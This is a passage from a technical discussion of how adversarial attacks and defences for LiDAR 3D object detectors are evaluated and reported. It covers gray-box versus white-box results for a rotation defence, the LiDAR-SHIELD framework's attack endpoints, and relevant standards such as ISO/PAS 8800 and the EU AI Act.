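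| Search | PGD, 40 steps of 0.33 cm, random start |
| Restarts | **blank** |
| Clean mAP, undefended | 67.2 |
| Clean mAP, with rotation | **blank** |
| mAP under attack, undefended | 4.9 |
| mAP under gray-box attack, with rotation | 40.0 |
| mAP under white-box attack, with rotation | 5.1 |
| The same with 2 per cent of points deleted | undefended 43.8, gray-box 43.3, white-box **blank** |
| White-box mAP at other budgets | **blank** |
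| Masking checks on the defended system | **blank** |
| AP by class and distance, errors in position, size and heading | **blank** |
| False boxes per scan | **blank** |
| Added delay | **blank** |
| Code | public |

Rotation raises mAP by 35.1 points against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but by only about 0.3 against one who does. Listing both results side by side makes it clear that rotation is not a strong defence. An abstract that gave only the first number would be misleading, even though the number is accurate.

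Some blanks are more serious than others. Restarts, other search methods and masking checks could only lower the white-box score, which at 5.1 is already almost as low as the score without a defence, so filling in those rows wouldn't change the conclusion. If the white-box score had been 40, the same blanks would have left the defence's main claim unsupported.

The missing clean score matters more than the missing delay measurement. Rotation moves some distant cars out of the area that PointPillars covers, so the defended system may be less accurate than the original when there is no attack, which is nearly always the case. A single pass over the validation scans, with no attack and no gradients, would show whether it is. The delay is probably tiny, since rotating a scan takes only a few multiplications per point, but it is just as easy to measure.

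For a more promising defence, a tester can save time by measuring clean accuracy first, because a large loss there makes the other tests unnecessary. A gray-box test comes next, since a defence that fails it will fail the white-box test too. Only a defence that passes both needs the adaptive white-box attack, which takes a lot of time because of its restarts and checks.

### What LiDAR-SHIELD standardises

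Much of the effort in such tests goes into getting other people's code to run, because attack code often works only with one detector and one set of software versions. *LiDAR-SHIELD* avoids this problem by leaving the detector in its own software environment. The attack program runs separately and communicates with the detector through three web endpoints, each for one task.

1. The attack program calls `/info`, which returns facts about the model, such as its number of classes and the form of its input.
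2. It sends the clean scan to `/forward` and receives the predicted boxes.
3. It runs the attack. White-box attacks call `/gradient` to obtain the gradient of the detection loss, while black-box attacks use only `/forward`.
4. It sends the finished attacked scan to `/forward` and stores the boxes for scoring.

To add a new detector to the framework, a researcher writes one function that loads the model and its loss. A separate adapter handles each dataset. The same attack code can then run against any detector, which removes one common reason scores differ between papers. The framework also supports segmentation networks.

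The published experiments cover several of the reporting items above. They use fixed step sizes and three budgets for every white-box attack. Besides the mAP ratio, they report the Chamfer distance, which shows how much each attack altered the scan by measuring how far the points of one cloud lie from their nearest neighbours in the other. When points were shifted on KITTI, PointPillars kept 33.02 per cent of its mAP at a budget of 5 centimetres, 19.56 per cent at 7 and 10.59 per cent at 10, falling as expected as the budget grew.

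The curve for added points doesn't fall steadily as the budget grows. SECOND kept 71.73 per cent of its mAP when the 300 new points could move by up to 30 centimetres, 65.28 per cent at 50 centimetres and 71.12 per cent at 70. *LiDAR-SHIELD* suggests that a large budget carries the points away from the places where they do most harm. This may well be what happened, but a good search would have avoided it, since the larger budget still allows moves of 50 centimetres or less. Under the strongest attack at 70 centimetres, SECOND would therefore keep at most about 65 per cent of its mAP, and possibly much less.

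The paper also describes white-box attacks as setting an upper bound on the risk, which is true only if the attack finds the worst-case perturbation. Ordinary PGD follows misleading gradients on SECOND, and the framework passes on whatever gradient the detector's software returns. The framework would make the missing checks easy to add, because a transfer attack needs only the `/gradient` endpoint of one detector and the `/forward` endpoint of another.

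*LiDAR-SHIELD* tests no defences and includes no adaptive attacks, but its design could accommodate both. If a researcher put a purifier in front of the detector and every endpoint used it, `/forward` would return the defended system's boxes and `/gradient` would return a gradient that passes through the purifier. Standard PGD would then be a white-box attack. If `/gradient` skipped the purifier, the same command would run a gray-box attack, and the output would not show which of the two had been run.

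A version for defences could solve this by offering two gradients, one for the bare detector and one for the defended system, and listing in `/info` which parts of the system each one covers. The gray-box and white-box scores would then come from the same attack code with one setting changed. The framework still couldn't adapt an attack automatically. Someone who understands the defence would have to write the substitute gradient for a step such as rounding, or set up the averaging for a random defence.

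### Official guidance

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in a vehicle's AI components. It guides manufacturers in deriving safety requirements for an AI component and gathering evidence that the component meets them. It doesn't prescribe an attack or a perturbation budget for 3D detectors, or a score that a defended system must reach.

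Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a high-risk AI system fail, and explicitly mentions adversarial examples. For cars, these requirements take effect only through separate vehicle-approval rules, and the article doesn't specify what the attacker should know in a test. Cheng and colleagues cite the Act as a reason to evaluate physical attacks, but they chose the objects, detectors and success measure in their protocol themselves.
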